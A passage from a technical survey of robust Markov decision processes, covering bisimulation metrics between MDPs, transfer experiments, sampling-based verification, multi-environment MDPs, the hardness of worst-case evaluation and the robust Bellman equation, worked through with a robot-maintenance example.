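The proof uses the same reasoning as the Wasserstein bound on value, but the analyst no longer has to choose a distance between states, because the bisimulation metric is defined from the rewards and transitions. The optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/c_R under this metric, so the analyst doesn't have to find one separately.

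The bound can fail without the condition on c_T. With both weights at 0.5, the distance between Working and Broken is 0.99. Dividing by c_R gives 1.98, far below the true difference of 9.17, because a small c_T gives too little weight to the distant future.

Many later papers set c_R to 1 and keep c_T = γ. This multiplies every distance by 1/(1 − γ) and puts it on the same scale as value. The examples below use this scale.

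### States of two different MDPs

An analyst can use the metric to compare states of two MDPs by first combining them into one MDP, with no transitions between the two halves. Song, Gao and colleagues (2016) instead apply the equation directly to pairs with one state from each MDP in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Their method allows the MDPs to have different numbers of states, but requires them to describe states with the same kind of variables, have matching actions, and give equal rewards for reaching the same goals.

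Suppose that in the perturbed MDP, Fast breaks a Fresh robot with probability 0.01 and makes it Worn with probability 0.1, but breaks a Worn robot with probability 0.03. Careful leaves either kind as it is, and the rewards are unchanged. Solving the equation gives these distances:

| | Fresh | Worn | Broken (perturbed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.59 | 1.30 | 9.17 |
| Broken (nominal) | 8.64 | 8.00 | 0 |

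The entry for Working and Worn comes from Fast. The optimal transport plan moves probability 0.97 from Working to Worn and 0.02 from Working to Broken, and leaves 0.01 on Broken. The distance y therefore satisfies y = 0.9 (0.97y + 0.02 · 9.17), which gives y ≈ 1.30.

The optimal value is 9.17 in Working, 8.64 in Fresh and 8 in Worn, where the operator should switch to Careful. The values in Fresh and Worn differ from the value in Working by 0.53 and 1.17, slightly less than the distances of 0.59 and 1.30. The distances are larger because the metric takes the maximum over all actions, including those that a good policy would avoid.

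### From state distances to one number

To compare whole MDPs, Song and colleagues combine the state distances in two ways. One is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any state to its nearest counterpart in the other MDP. For the robot it is 1.30, the distance from Worn to its nearest counterpart, Working.

The second way is the Kantorovich distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It spreads a total weight of 1 equally over the states of each MDP and finds the way of moving one set of weights onto the other that minimizes the total of weight times distance moved.

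Song and colleagues prefer the Kantorovich distance when it is feasible to compute, because a single unusual state can determine the Hausdorff distance. They illustrate this with two small mazes. The first has four cells: a start, a goal and two cells in between, each on its own route. In the second maze, an obstacle blocks one of the routes. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and c_T is 0.5, so no distance can exceed 20. The blocked cell is at distance 20 from every state of the second maze, so the Hausdorff distance is 20. In the Kantorovich distance, this cell has a weight of only ¼ and contributes 5 to a total of 8.75.

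Even 8.75 is a large distance for two mazes that are equally easy to solve. The open route is the same length in both, so with a discount factor of 0.5 the start has a value of 5 in each. But the distance between the two starts is 10, because moving towards the obstacle has different consequences in the two mazes.

The Kantorovich distance can also be positive when it should be zero, as when a state splits into identical copies. Suppose Working splits into two. The nominal MDP has a weight of ½ on Working and ½ on Broken, while the perturbed one has ⅓ on each of its three states. A weight of ⅙ must therefore move from Broken to a copy of Working, which makes the distance 9.17/6 = 1.53, although the robot has not changed. The Hausdorff distance is correctly zero. Weighting states by how often a policy visits them, instead of equally, would also remove the problem.

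A guarantee may depend on an unusual state. If one of a perturbed MDP's 100 states is a trap at distance 9 from every nominal state, the trap adds only 0.09 to the Kantorovich distance but raises the Hausdorff distance to at least 9. A small Hausdorff distance ensures that every perturbed state has a nominal counterpart of similar optimal value. The shutdown theorem of Gunter and colleagues uses a metric built on such comparisons.

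*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) takes a third option and compares only the two starting states. If the robot starts in Working in one MDP and in Fresh in the other, the distance is 0.59. This distance directly bounds the difference between the best values the operator can expect in the two MDPs, and it is unaffected by states the agent can never reach.

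### What the generalised metric adds

Song and colleagues tested their distance mainly by experiment. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) study the same equation with c_R = 1 and c_T = γ. They prove that the resulting distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality for states of three different MDPs. An engineer can therefore add distances along a chain of models to get an upper bound on the distance between its ends, even if all the models have different states.

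They also connect the metric to TV. If two MDPs do have the same states, the distance between a state and its own counterpart is at most

1/(1 − γ) × max over s, a of { |r(s, a) − r′(s, a)| + γR/(1 − γ) · TV(s, a) }

where R is the largest difference in reward between any nominal state and any perturbed state under the same action. With R = 1, this is the combined distance for reward and transition errors given earlier, divided by 1 − γ, so it reproduces the simulation lemma. It also shares the lemma's double counting, and removing that gives the tight bound of Lobel and Parr. The metric itself can be smaller than either bound. If the breakdown rate of Fast rises from 0.01 to 0.06, the two Working states are 2.68 apart, which is exactly the value lost by always choosing Fast.

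A third result concerns policy transfer, in which an agent learns a policy in a source MDP and uses it in a target MDP. In each target state s′, the agent acts as the policy would in a chosen source state f(s′). If the policy is optimal in the source, its loss of value in the target is at most

2/(1 − γ) × max over s′ of d(f(s′), s′)

Suppose the operator of the split robot treats both Fresh and Worn as Working and always chooses Fast. The largest distance is 1.30, so the bound is 26, although no policy can be worth more than 10. The true loss comes from running a Worn robot Fast instead of Careful, and is at most 0.13.

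The same methods halve an earlier bound on how much merging states can change the optimal values. The change is at most σ/(1 − γ) if every state is within σ of the state that represents it.

The equation also depends on how actions are labelled. If someone swaps the labels Fast and Careful, it compares Fast with Careful and puts the two Working states 2.59 apart. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, match each action in either MDP with the most similar action in the other and take the largest of the resulting distances. The relabelled robot is then at distance zero from the original. The bound on optimal values holds even if the two MDPs have different numbers of actions. To transfer a policy, however, the engineer must also translate its actions, and a poor translation adds to the loss.

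All these versions concern optimal values or consider every action. Tao and colleagues give a variant for one particular policy that first averages rewards and transition probabilities over the policy's choices. It bounds the difference in that policy's value and ignores actions the policy never takes.

### Comparing whole trajectories

*A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning* (Banse, Renganathan and Jungers, 2024) also fixes the policies, but compares entire sequences of states. If two sequences first differ at step k, with the starting state as step 0, their distance is 2⁻ᵏ. The Cantor-Kantorovich metric is the resulting Wasserstein distance between the two MDPs' distributions over sequences. Stopping after N steps changes the result by at most 2⁻ᴺ, so a short horizon is usually enough.

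This measures how soon two processes separate, which a comparison of single rows doesn't show. But it assumes that the states correspond one to one, so it doesn't handle split or added states. It also leaves out rewards, although Banse and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward distance.

The fixed factor of ½ per step acts like a steep discount. Suppose the operator always chooses Fast, and the breakdown rate rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The Cantor-Kantorovich distance is only about 0.047, because most of the extra breakdowns come many steps after the start. With γ = 0.9, these later steps matter, and the policy loses 2.68 of its original value of 9.17. A small Cantor-Kantorovich distance therefore gives little assurance about the loss in value when γ is high.

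### The cost of computing the metric

Each pass of the fixed-point equation solves one transport problem for every action and every pair of states. According to Ferns and colleagues, a pass takes on the order of |A||S|⁴ log|S| operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. Doubling the number of states multiplies the work by at least 16. Finding exact bisimulation groups takes only |A||S|³ operations in total.

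Computing distances between two MDPs directly takes less work than combining them into one large MDP first. If each has 100 states, the combined MDP has 200² = 40,000 ordered pairs of states, while the direct method needs only the 100 · 100 = 10,000 pairs with one state from each MDP. When actions are deterministic, as in the mazes of Song and colleagues, there are no transport problems to solve, because the distance between two transition rows is the distance between the two next states.

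Ferns and colleagues also tested a shortcut that finds the exact bisimulation groups, sets the distance between different groups to 1, and applies the equation once. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster in their experiments. But on a 5 × 5 grid with γ = 0.9, it was almost useless for merging similar states, because it went abruptly from merging nothing to merging everything as the tolerance grew.

The shortcut is fragile in the same way as exact bisimulation. In the robot example, on the scale from 0 to 1, the full metric puts Working and Worn 0.13 apart, but the shortcut puts them 0.9 apart. Their breakdown rates differ, so they belong to different groups, and any probability moved between them counts at the maximum distance.

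If the transition probabilities are unknown, an engineer also needs data. Tao and colleagues derive the number of samples per state and action that keeps the error in the distance below ε with probability 1 − α:

K ≥ ln(2/α) γ² R² |S|² / ( 2ε² (1 − γ)⁴ )

For 20 states, γ = 0.9, R = 1, ε = 1 and α = 0.05, that is about 6 million samples. The derivation applies its probability bound to each transition probability separately. If all of them must be accurate at once, for two MDPs with 5 actions each, the number rises to about 19 million. These are worst-case figures, and they grow quickly as γ approaches 1.

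Tao and colleagues keep only the states that appear often enough in the data from the real system, add every state the simulator can reach from these, and compute the metric on the reduced sets. This makes the calculation feasible, but the result doesn't cover parts of the real system that the data missed.

### The metric as a robust value

Pérez found that the bisimulation metric is the solution of a robust MDP, even though the original MDP has no uncertainty. Each state of the robust MDP is a pair (s, t) of original states. When the agent picks an action a, it receives the reward (1 − γ)|r(s, a) − r(t, a)|. Both s and t then transition according to their own probabilities under a, but an adversary chooses how the two next states are paired.

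In the pair (Working, Worn), for example, Fast breaks the first robot with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.03. The adversary does better by making the second robot break whenever the first does than by letting them break independently, because this reduces the probability that only one breaks to 0.02. The possible pairings are exactly the transport plans between the two rows, and the adversary's best choice is the optimal transport plan.

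The agent tries to expose differences between the two states, and the adversary tries to hide them. The best value the agent can guarantee satisfies

V(s, t) = max over a of { (1 − γ)|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ min over pairings of E[ V(s′, t′) ] }

This is the fixed-point equation for d with the usual weights. It has only one solution, so the robust value of each pair equals its bisimulation distance. Earlier work had shown that the metric is the value function of some ordinary MDP in which the optimal pairing is already fixed. The new construction does not require knowing that pairing in advance.

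The adversary chooses the pairing separately for each pair of states and each action, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. Algorithms for sa-rectangular robust MDPs can therefore compute the metric. One is robust policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy in its worst case and then improves it. Pérez proves that this algorithm takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

Pérez compared policy iteration with fixed-point iteration on three maps of Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole. Both methods computed the distance between the starting cell and its neighbour with γ = 0.9. One version of policy iteration also discarded actions that were provably suboptimal.

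| Map | Pairs of states | Fixed-point iteration | Robust policy iteration | With discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 625 | 333 s | 15 s | 12 s |
| 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 5,298 s | 392 s | 314 s |
| 20 × 20 | 160,000 | over 2 hours | out of memory | out of memory |

Without discarding, policy iteration was 22 times faster than the fixed-point method on the small map and 13 times faster on the middle one. It needed about 7 or 8 iterations, while the fixed-point method needed 143. Part of the gap comes from the required precision of one in a million, since the fixed-point method could stop earlier with a looser tolerance.

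No method finished on the largest map, which has only 400 states. Fixed-point iteration solves many small linear programs, while policy iteration evaluates each policy by solving a single large one. On this map, the large program needed more than the computer's 32 GB of memory. The new method speeds up the calculation for small MDPs but doesn't make it practical for large ones.

### Whether the distances predict transfer

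If a small distance means two MDPs are alike, a policy or value function learned in one should be useful in the other. Several groups have tested this, with mixed results.

Song and colleagues generated a random 10 × 10 maze as the target and a series of other mazes as sources. They solved each source, used its values as the starting point for the target, and measured how quickly they could then solve the target. When the source was closer to the target in Kantorovich distance, value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, needed fewer passes, and a learning agent earned more reward in its first 50 episodes. Sources at a Kantorovich distance below 5 had obstacles in similar places to the target's, while those near 25 looked quite different. The evidence consists of scatter plots with fitted curves, without correlation coefficients. Sources closer in Hausdorff distance did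 not help more.

A second test ranked 100 source mazes by distance and transferred values from the nearest ones. Value iteration took 20 passes without transfer. Starting from the four nearest sources, it took 1, 11, 15 and 14 passes under the Kantorovich distance, and 1, 11, 14 and 14 under the Hausdorff distance. The single pass from the nearest source suggests that its values were almost the same as the target maze's. Even a distance that doesn't track transfer over its whole range may therefore pick out a few good sources.

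These distances used c_T = 0.5, while the agents had a discount factor of 0.9, so the value bound of Ferns and colleagues doesn't apply to the distances. They may still rank sources well, but they give no guaranteed bound on the loss. In their first study, Tao and colleagues transferred policies between random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. The measure of Song and colleagues was sometimes smaller than the actual loss, while the new bound never was, as the theorem requires.

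The bound is valid but can be loose, as it is for the robot, where it equals 26. In the later study, Tao and colleagues observed that twice the largest distance, without the division by 1 − γ, still exceeded the loss in every random trial. For the robot, this would give 2.6. They have not proved that this smaller value is always a bound, so it can serve as a rule of thumb but not as a guarantee.

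Banse and colleagues used a 10 × 10 target grid in which the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability ½ and in each of the other three with probability ⅙. They created 100 source grids that differed only in the probability of moving in the chosen direction, drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent learned in each source grid and then continued learning in the target, starting from what it had learned. They measured the jumpstart, which is the gain in reward at the start of learning in the target.

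For sources in which the chosen direction succeeded less than half the time, the jumpstart fell as the Cantor-Kantorovich distance grew. Banse and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. For the other sources, transfer always helped, even when the source was far from the target, because the learned policy was also optimal in the target.

The design makes the task easy for any distance because only one probability varied. Any measure that grows with the gap between that probability and ½ would have ranked the sources below ½ in the same order. When the probability is below ¼, the agent is less likely to move in the direction it chooses than in any other, so it learns not to aim at the goal. This reversal may explain part of the correlation.

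The most realistic test is the wireless-network experiment in the later study by Tao and colleagues, in which an agent had to divide a real network's resources among a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The researchers built hundreds of candidate simulators from recorded data and computed each one's distance from the real network. They then trained an agent in each simulator and ran its policy on the real network. The loss in data throughput, compared with the best policy, rose roughly linearly with the distance. A simpler measure based on TV showed the same trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly, perhaps because it measures single-step errors but not their later effects. All the simulators modeled the same network, so the result supports using the metric to choose among versions of one simulator but provides less evidence about comparing different tasks.

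In *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues (2022) computed similarities between the states of two grid worlds with a related recursive method, which also matches actions by how alike they are. When they reduced the table of similarities to a single Hausdorff or Kantorovich distance between the two tasks, that distance "did not correlate well with transfer". However, agents that used the table itself to decide which source states to copy values from learned better than agents using the earlier methods alone.

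Reducing the distance between two tasks to a single number hides whether they differ near the goal or in a corner that the agent never visits, which may explain why studies with different sets of tasks disagree. The transfer bound of Tao and colleagues also uses individual states, since it depends on which source state is matched to each target state. An engineer who wants to reuse a policy may therefore learn more from the table of state distances than from any summary of it.

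## Why the processes within a given distance cannot be listed

A guarantee covers every MDP within the radius, but it usually cannot be checked by listing those MDPs and solving each one, because there are uncountably many. In the robot example, the breakdown rate of Fast can be any real number from 0 to 0.06 within a TV of 0.05, and each number gives a different MDP. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-Regular Properties in Bounded-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that, in general, uncountably many MDPs also fit a model that gives only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The exceptions are special cases, such as a KL ball around an MDP in which every row has a single possible outcome.

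A short list can still be enough when only one number is uncertain. For example, the robot's breakdown rate might lie anywhere from 0 to 0.06 while the rest of its MDP is fixed. Every rate in that range is within 0.005 of one of the seven rates 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.06, so by the simulation lemma the value of always choosing Fast is within 90 · 0.005 = 0.45 of its value at a listed rate. The lowest listed value is 6.49, so always choosing Fast is worth at least 6.04 across the range. This approach fails when many numbers are uncertain.

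### How long the list would be

Even a tiny MDP with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rows. Each row consists of 10 probabilities that sum to 1, so 9 of them are free, and the whole MDP has 450 free numbers. Trying seven values for each would give 7⁴⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁸⁰.

A much cruder list allows only two variants of each row, perhaps one optimistic and one pessimistic. It has 2⁵⁰ members, about 10¹⁵. A computer that solved a million MDPs per second would need 36 years to solve them all.

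Even the corners of the uncertainty set are too numerous to list. If the rows vary independently and the policy is fixed, some corner is always a worst case, because the policy's value never changes direction as one row moves along a straight line. *Wasserstein Distance to Independence Models* (Çelik, Jamneshan and colleagues, 2020) describes a Wasserstein ball over n outcomes as the smallest convex set containing n(n − 1) particular points. *Voronoi diagrams of algebraic varieties under polyhedral norms* (2022) gives these points for any centre and radius. When all states are at distance 1 from each other, the ball is a TV ball, and each point comes from moving probability equal to the radius from one next state to another. With 10 next states there are 10 · 9 = 90 such moves, each giving a corner if no nominal probability is smaller than the radius. The whole set then has 90⁵⁰ corners,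 about 5 · 10⁹⁷.

Two refinements shorten this list, but it is still too long to enumerate. A fixed deterministic policy uses only 10 of the 50 rows, which leaves 90¹⁰ corners, about 3.5 · 10¹⁹. If the states lie in a line, with distance 1 between neighbours, a Wasserstein ball has only 18 corners per row, because a long move is an average of moves between neighbours. All 50 rows together still have 18⁵⁰ corners, about 6 · 10⁶².

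If the rows are coupled, the worst MDP need not be at a corner. Suppose a drone crashes exactly when a gust hits it at one state and no gust hits it at the next, and the probability of a gust is the same unknown p at both states. The probability of a crash is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. It is zero at both ends of the range, p = 0 and p = 1, so an engineer who checked only the ends would wrongly conclude that the drone never crashes.

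### What a random sample can establish

Engineers often test a policy on randomly perturbed copies of a simulator. This can reveal a failure, but finding none is weak evidence about the worst case, because the worst MDP usually combines many harmful changes. If it is one of the 2⁵⁰ combinations in the crude list, a million random draws have about a one in a billion chance of including it.

Random sampling rarely finds even an MDP close to the worst one. Suppose a robot must pass through 50 stages, and the breakdown rate at each stage can independently be anything from 0 to 0.02. In the worst MDP every rate is 0.02, and the robot finishes with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. If an engineer draws the rates uniformly at random, high rates at some stages offset low rates at others, so most sampled MDPs have a success probability near 0.60. The lowest success probability is typically about 0.53 in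 a sample of 688 and about 0.50 in a sample of a million.

The sample does support a statistical statement, which Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, work out. Suppose that fewer than a share η of all MDPs, weighted by how likely the sampling is to draw them, meet some requirement. The probability that N independent draws all meet it is then below ηᴺ. If all N do meet it, the engineer can conclude with confidence β that the share is at least (1 − β)^(1/N). To reach a chosen η, the number of samples must be at least

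N = log(1 − β) / log η

For β = 0.999 and η = 0.99, this gives 688 samples. Badings and colleagues prove that the engineer may set the requirement after sampling, at the lowest success probability among the samples. In the 50-stage example, the engineer can therefore be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of MDPs drawn in the same way have a success probability of 0.53 or more. This can hold even if the worst case is 0.36.

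The formula for N does not include the number of states or uncertain parameters, so the method is practical for large models. Badings and colleagues applied it to a drone model with 900 random parameters, and across their benchmarks a few thousand samples gave tight bounds. The method also works when some samples fail. If 2 of 10 sampled MDPs miss a requirement fixed in advance, they conclude with 90% confidence that at least 38.8% of MDPs meet it. This bound is cautious, since the standard exact bound for a binomial proportion is 55%.

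Such a statement is only as meaningful as the distribution from which the sample is drawn. For the drone, the distribution comes from historical weather data, and the requirement is that the drone can complete its mission on, say, 90% of days. A worst-case guarantee would be unsuitable there, because a rare storm might make the mission impossible under any policy. A uniform sample from a ball around a nominal MDP has no comparable meaning unless the nominal MDP's actual errors are also uniformly distributed.

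Badings and colleagues also assume that the operator knows the day's weather and picks a policy to suit it. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead computes a single policy from the sampled MDPs. It chooses and tests the policy on the same samples, so passing all of them is weaker evidence. The paper therefore counts the samples that determined the solution and uses that count to bound the probability that the policy fails in a newly drawn MDP.

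### Families that can be listed

Sometimes the set of possible MDPs is finite. A multi-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs, called environments, that share their states and actions but differ in their transitions. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) mentions several sources of such sets: experts may disagree about how a system behaves, a robot may not know where a fixed obstacle stands, or an attacker may be guessing a password. The analyst can then easily compute the worst case of a given memoryless policy by solving one set of linear equations per environment and taking the lowest value.

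This becomes slow when the family has millions of members. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that brings coffee to a desk in a room with a chair. Each position of the chair gives a different MDP. The robot scans the room on entering, so it can use a different policy for each position. For every position where it is possible, the manufacturer wants a policy that reaches the desk with 99% probability. Many positions can share a policy. For instance, the robot can keep to the left wall whenever the chair is on the right.

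Their algorithm stores the result in a policy tree, which repeatedly splits the family into smaller groups. For each group it runs two tests:

- It lets the agent choose both the action and the MDP that supplies the transition row, separately at every state. If the agent still misses the target probability, no MDP in the group has a successful policy.
- It lets an adversary choose the MDP at every state, while the agent chooses only the action. If the agent still reaches the target probability, one policy works for the whole group.

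If neither test gives an answer for the whole group, the algorithm splits the group and tests each part. In a small example with two MDPs, the best achievable probability is 0.8 in the cooperative test and 0.6 in the adversarial one. A target of 0.9 is therefore impossible in both MDPs, and a single policy achieves a target of 0.5 in both. A target of 0.7 falls between the two test results, so the algorithm has to split the group.

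The adversarial test is pessimistic because its adversary can switch between MDPs during a run, whereas a real chair would stay in one place during the run. Allowing these switches lets the test treat each state separately, which makes the calculation fast. On one benchmark, the algorithm took less than 30 minutes to find 246 policies that cover 94 million MDPs, an average of about 380,000 MDPs per policy. Solving the MDPs one by one covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours, and at that rate the whole family would take 27 days.

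A policy tree helps only if the agent can tell which group it is in. Otherwise a single policy has to work in every environment, and that policy can be complicated even when only two environments are listed.

### Two environments can require memory

Grand-Clément gives an example of two environments, each with a start state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. From the start state, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad state. The environments differ only in which action leads to which state. After either outcome, the agent returns to the start state and chooses again, so it can collect a reward of 1 every second step.

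A memoryless policy picks the first action with some fixed probability x. It reaches the good state with probability x in one environment and 1 − x in the other, so the best worst case is x = ½. At γ = 0.9 the value is

½ · γ/(1 − γ²) = 2.37

An agent with memory can also toss a coin the first time. The outcome then tells it which environment it is in, and from its second choice onwards it always reaches the good state. The value is

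γ (½ + γ²/(1 − γ²)) = 4.29

This is close to the 4.74 that an agent would earn if it knew the environment from the start. A policy that depends on the time step but not on past outcomes earns at most 2.37 in the worse of the two environments, because its values in the two add up to 4.74 whatever probabilities it uses.

As with uncertain rewards, learning from past outcomes gives no advantage if the set also contains all mixtures of the two environments. No policy can then guarantee more than 2.37. Suilen and colleagues attribute the need for memory in multi-environment MDPs to the lack of such mixtures. They also point out that any multi-environment MDP is a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part of the state is which environment the process is in.

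With more environments, an agent may have to remember a lot. van der Vegt and colleagues study policies that must reach a target with probability 1 in every environment. In one of their examples, the agent must name the environment, and it fails if it answers wrongly, but it can first ask questions that rule out some environments. The set of remaining candidates only shrinks, but n environments have 2ⁿ possible sets, about a million for n = 20, and the smallest successful policy can need memory that grows exponentially with n. Deciding whether such a policy exists takes polynomial time for two environments. For an unlimited number, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

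Maximising the worst-case reward over a fixed number of steps is also PSPACE-complete for a finite list. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove that if the policy has no memory and may use only the current state and time, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Polynomials arise because the policy's value in each environment is a polynomial in its action probabilities, and the same probabilities must satisfy the inequalities for every environment. The best probabilities can be irrational. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best memoryless policy picks one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

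If the policy must also be deterministic, the number of candidates is finite, but deciding whether one of them works in every listed environment is still NP-complete, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids trying every combination of policy and environment. A logic solver fixes some of the choices, and a second program computes the best value that any completion could reach. If that value is too low, the solver discards all the completions together. In the paper's example, a beetle crosses a grid and must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Once the solver has fixed the directions for three colours, a single calculation can exclude every direction for the fourth. The method can also prove that no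 sufficiently small decision tree describes a robust policy. In the worst case, it may still have to check an exponential number of combinations.

### Searching for the worst MDP directly

An analyst can state a guarantee without listing every process, by finding the process in which the policy's value is lowest or a lower bound on its value across all of them. To do this, the analyst can treat the perturbed transition probabilities as variables and minimise the policy's value over them.

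Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, search for the MDP on which a policy does worst when an attacker can change transition probabilities within a ball around the original ones. Their examples include a robot carrying packages through a warehouse and a protocol that keeps wireless transmissions from colliding. They use a standard numerical optimiser, which follows the slope of the objective downhill. Deriving a formula for the objective once and reusing it is faster when few probabilities can change, but recomputing the objective at each step is faster when many can. The optimiser can stop at a point that is worse for the policy than everything nearby but not the worst overall. The MDP it returns therefore proves that the policy can do that badly, but a worse MDP may exist within the ball.

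For general convex sets, no known algorithm avoids this problem efficiently in every case. Grand-Clément proves that even for one fixed policy, deciding whether its worst-case value is at most a given number can be NP-hard. The proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors, turns a well-known hard problem about networks into a question about a robust value.

The network consists of n points joined by one-way links. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the links that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. Finding out whether a network has one is NP-complete. To translate the question, make each point a state with a single action, so that there is only one policy. Pick one point as home. The process starts there, and the reward is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities that satisfy three conditions:

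- the process moves only along links;
- the probabilities leaving each point sum to 1;
- the probabilities arriving at each point also sum to 1.

These conditions are linear, so the set is convex. If no probabilities satisfy them, which is easy to check, the network has no Hamiltonian cycle.

The adversary tries to keep the process away from home for as long as possible. Without the condition on arrivals, the adversary could send the process into a loop that never leads back. The condition ensures that a process equally likely to be at any point remains so after each step. In the long run, a process that starts at home therefore spends equal time at every point it can reach. There are at most n such points, so the process returns home at least once every n steps on average.

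Let τ be the random number of steps until the next return. Each return starts the process afresh, so its value is

1 + E[γ^τ] + E[γ^τ]² + … = 1/(1 − E[γ^τ])

Irregular returns only help the policy. At γ = 0.9, returning after 1 or 3 steps with equal probability gives E[γ^τ] = 0.8145, while always returning after 2 steps gives 0.81. In general, E[γ^τ] is at least γ raised to the average of τ, a case of Jensen's inequality. Since that average is at most n, the value can never be less than

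1/(1 − γⁿ)

and it equals this bound only if every return takes exactly n steps.

If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can attain the bound by making the process follow the cycle. Conversely, suppose some choice of probabilities attains the bound. The process may choose randomly among several next points, but by a theorem of Birkhoff, its probabilities are a weighted average of deterministic rules, each of which sends every point along one link and sends exactly one point to each destination. Starting from home, any rule with positive weight traces out a cycle. If this cycle had fewer than n points, the random process would have some chance of following it and returning home in fewer than n steps. But every return takes exactly n steps, so the cycle visits all n points and is Hamiltonian.

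With four points and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91. If the links join the points only into two separate pairs, the process returns to its starting point every second step and the value is 5.26, which is above the bound, so there is no Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm that could always find the worst-case value efficiently would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem efficiently.

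The result is surprising because the opposite task, finding the best policy for fixed transition probabilities, can be done efficiently, and the policy and the transition probabilities enter the formula for value in much the same way. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the sets from which they are chosen. An agent's choice of action in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. In the network, the more probability one point sends to a destination, the less the other points may send there, so the adversary cannot choose the rows independently.

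## Finding the worst case when each state and action varies separately

When the rows vary independently, the adversary can choose each one by solving a small separate problem. In *Robust Dynamic Programming*, Iyengar (2005) showed that the Bellman equation and the standard algorithms for MDPs extend to the worst case in this case. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published closely related results the same year.

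### Rectangular sets

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it is a product of sets U(s, a), one for each state and action. The adversary may pick any row from U(s, a), regardless of the rows it picks for other state-action pairs. A set is s-rectangular if it is a product of sets U(s), one for each state, where U(s) contains the allowed combinations of rows for all the actions at s. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. The name comes from geometry, where a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes has the same range of y for every x.

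Grand-Clément gives a simple test for s-rectangularity. A hybrid of two MDPs uses the rows of the first at some states and the rows of the second at the rest. A set of MDPs is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every hybrid of any two of its members. The set for the drone with the same unknown gust probability p at two states fails this test, because it doesn't contain the hybrid with p = 0 at one state and p = 1 at the other.

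A ball under the maximum-over-rows distance is always sa-rectangular, whichever row distance the analyst uses, because it is the product of the separate balls around each row. This is the main reason researchers use the maximum so widely.

Other ways of combining row distances give other sets. If the analyst adds up the row distances at each state and limits each state's sum separately, the ball is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. If the limit applies to a sum or an average over all states, the ball is coupled.

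### The robust Bellman equation

If the policy is fixed and deterministic, the adversary faces an MDP of its own. It has the same states, its "action" at state s is the choice of a row from U(s, π(s)), and its reward is minus the agent's reward. Because the full set is a product of the sets U(s, a), the adversary can choose the row at each state independently, just as an agent can choose its action at each state in an ordinary MDP.

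The standard facts about MDPs therefore apply to the adversary. A single choice of rows is the worst from every starting state. The adversary gains nothing by switching rows between visits to a state, so the worst-case value is the same whether the true MDP stays fixed or drifts within the set.

If the agent chooses its actions to maximise its worst-case value, that value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

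V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over q in U(s, a) of Σ q(s′) V(s′) }

The minimisation over q, called the inner problem, involves only one row. For the MDP with 10 states and 5 actions, the adversary solves 50 problems with 10 probabilities each, instead of one problem with 450 free numbers.

The equation has exactly one solution, for much the same reason that the ordinary one does. Let V and W be two guesses that differ by at most Δ at every state.

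- Under any row q, the average of V is at most the average of W plus Δ.
- In particular, this is true of the row that is worst for W. The minimum for V can only be lower still, so it is at most the minimum for W plus Δ.
- Multiplying by γ and adding the reward leaves a difference of at most γΔ for each action, and taking the best action cannot increase it.

The same argument works with V and W swapped, so inserting the two guesses into the right-hand side gives results at most γΔ apart. Inserting two different solutions would leave them the same distance apart, so there cannot be two.

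This proof does not use rectangularity, so a similar equation for a coupled set, with a separate minimum at each state, would also have one solution. But the minimising rows might not occur together in any MDP in the set. The solution would then be only a lower bound on the robust value, possibly far below it.

### Robust value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration applies the equation repeatedly:

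1. Start with any guess for V, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every state and action, solve the inner problem with the current V.
3. Multiply each result by γ, add the reward, and set the new V(s) to the largest of these numbers over the actions.
4. Stop when no value changes by more than ε(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of the solution.

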